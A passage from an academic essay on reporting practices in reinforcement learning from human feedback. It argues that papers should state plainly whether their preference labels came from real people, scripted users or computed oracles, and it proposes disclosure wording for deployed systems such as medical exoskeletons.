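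Another version of the method compares whole runs and uses 5,000 comparisons per goal, or 400,000 for DarkRoom. That is expensive but possible. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* argues that its approach uses a labelling budget comparable to that of ordinary preference learning and spreads it over many tasks. The 5,000 comparisons per goal are close to the 5,500 labels that Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game, but the DarkRoom total is about 70 times as large. With step-by-step labels, even a single goal can take 100,000. The researchers suggest language models as cheaper labellers, and tested in a pilot study whether they can identify the better of two runs.

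*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* also used only computed labels for training, but people could replace its scripted users much more easily. Each scripted user gave 50 or 100 answers about single clips, which would take a person about four to seven minutes at the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured.

Inspecting a method's description can establish only that people could plausibly provide the feedback, because the description shows how many answers the method needs but not whether people can give them accurately. In *CueLearner*, for example, the correct hint is the direction in which expected future reward rises fastest. Nobody can calculate that by looking at a robot, so a person would choose from a few options instead. Only the experiment with people could show that such rough hints are enough for navigation. No comparable experiment tests the billiards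 agent, which needed 500 to 1,000 hints to cut training time by about a third. The late decline of the walkers taught by people would have been equally hard to predict from a description of the algorithm.

Usability therefore rests on a claim that may be untested. Researchers can test part of it by choosing a task with no reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues describe MineRL BASALT, a competition that sets tasks in the video game Minecraft and describes them in ordinary language. Writing a reward function for these tasks is very hard, so people judge the agents by comparing them in pairs. The competition accepts any method, including plain imitation of human players. An algorithm with a hidden dependence on the true reward, even just for tuning, would have problems immediately.

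### When the name depends on a budget

Requiring evidence that an algorithm works with people would solve this problem, but whether it counted as a human-feedback method would then depend on whether somebody had paid for a user study. If two laboratories invented the same algorithm and only one could afford the study, only that laboratory could correctly call it a human-feedback method.

It is also unclear how much evidence would be enough. Schiavi and colleagues tested people's hints on one of their two tasks. Christiano and colleagues often had only one run per task with human labels, while Metcalf and colleagues had over 2,000 people but only one robot. A method might also work with robotics students but fail with the patients it was meant for.

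The definition also wrongly makes a method's classification depend on whether it works. People gave 5,500 labels for the game Q*bert, and the agent never got past the first level. The result was disappointing, but the experiment still used human feedback.

Medicine deals with this by calling an untested compound a drug candidate, a name that makes clear both its purpose and the lack of evidence. An algorithm tested only with an oracle could similarly be called a candidate for learning from people. "Designed for human feedback" is close to this in meaning, as long as the researchers also state what they tested the algorithm with. Usability is then the best way to classify the algorithm, and the source of the feedback is the best way to describe the experiment. Validation is a separate question about the evidence.

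### Wording that identifies the label source

Some names leave the source of the feedback open, such as "preference-based reinforcement learning" and, for language models, the RLHF Book's "preference fine-tuning". Either would suit an algorithm that accepts labels from any source. Other names include the source, such as RLAIF or the "forward-model feedback" of Lan and colleagues. The experiments in B-Pref would then be called reinforcement learning from scripted feedback.

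A plain sentence in the abstract stating where the preferences came from would be more useful than a new name. New names become unwieldy when an experiment mixes several sources, and most readers already use RLHF for a whole family of algorithms. The table gives possible wording for three of the papers.

| Work | Its own wording | Wording that gives the source |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* | "reward-free" | The learner receives no rewards. A program computed its training labels from the true reward or from optimal advantages. |
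| *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* | "human-provided" | Thirty scripted users supplied all the labels. |
| Schiavi and colleagues | "designed for human feedback" | Programs gave the hints in simulation. People gave them for navigation with a real robot. |

The methods section should then give the exact rule behind any computed labels, because small details can change them completely. As printed, the definitions for DarkRoom give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, end the run there, and don't discount later rewards. The goal is never more than 18 moves away and the agent has 100 steps, so an optimal agent still reaches it after a wrong move. Every move therefore has an advantage of zero, which makes every label random. The transformer did learn from the labels, so the experiments probably used a rule that favours arriving sooner, such as a discount, but a reader who wanted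 to repeat them would have to guess which rule.

When people give the labels, readers need to know how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what they saw and were told. Without the instructions, readers can't tell whether contractors judged a robot's walk or copied a number. Researchers should also report any other use of the true reward, such as to choose settings or exclude labellers.

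Deployed systems need a fuller account, because the people affected by them can't inspect the experiments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, 2023) proposes auditing and disclosure standards for systems trained with RLHF, to improve public oversight. These could naturally include the source of the labels, but a single percentage would be a poor way to report it. Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of responses, and a reward model trained on those comparisons labels another 990,000 pairs. People gave only 1% of the labels, but all the others depend on theirs. A better disclosure would state, stage by stage, who or what made the labels and who checked them.

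This could matter for products such as the powered exoskeleton, which supports a patient's legs and is one of the examples in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. The United States regulates medical exoskeletons as prescription devices and requires software validation and clinical evaluation. The researchers tested their method only on simulated robots. A manufacturer that used it in a real exoskeleton would badly mislead a patient by describing the device as "trained on the preferences of 30 users" if those users were 30 sets of weights in a script.
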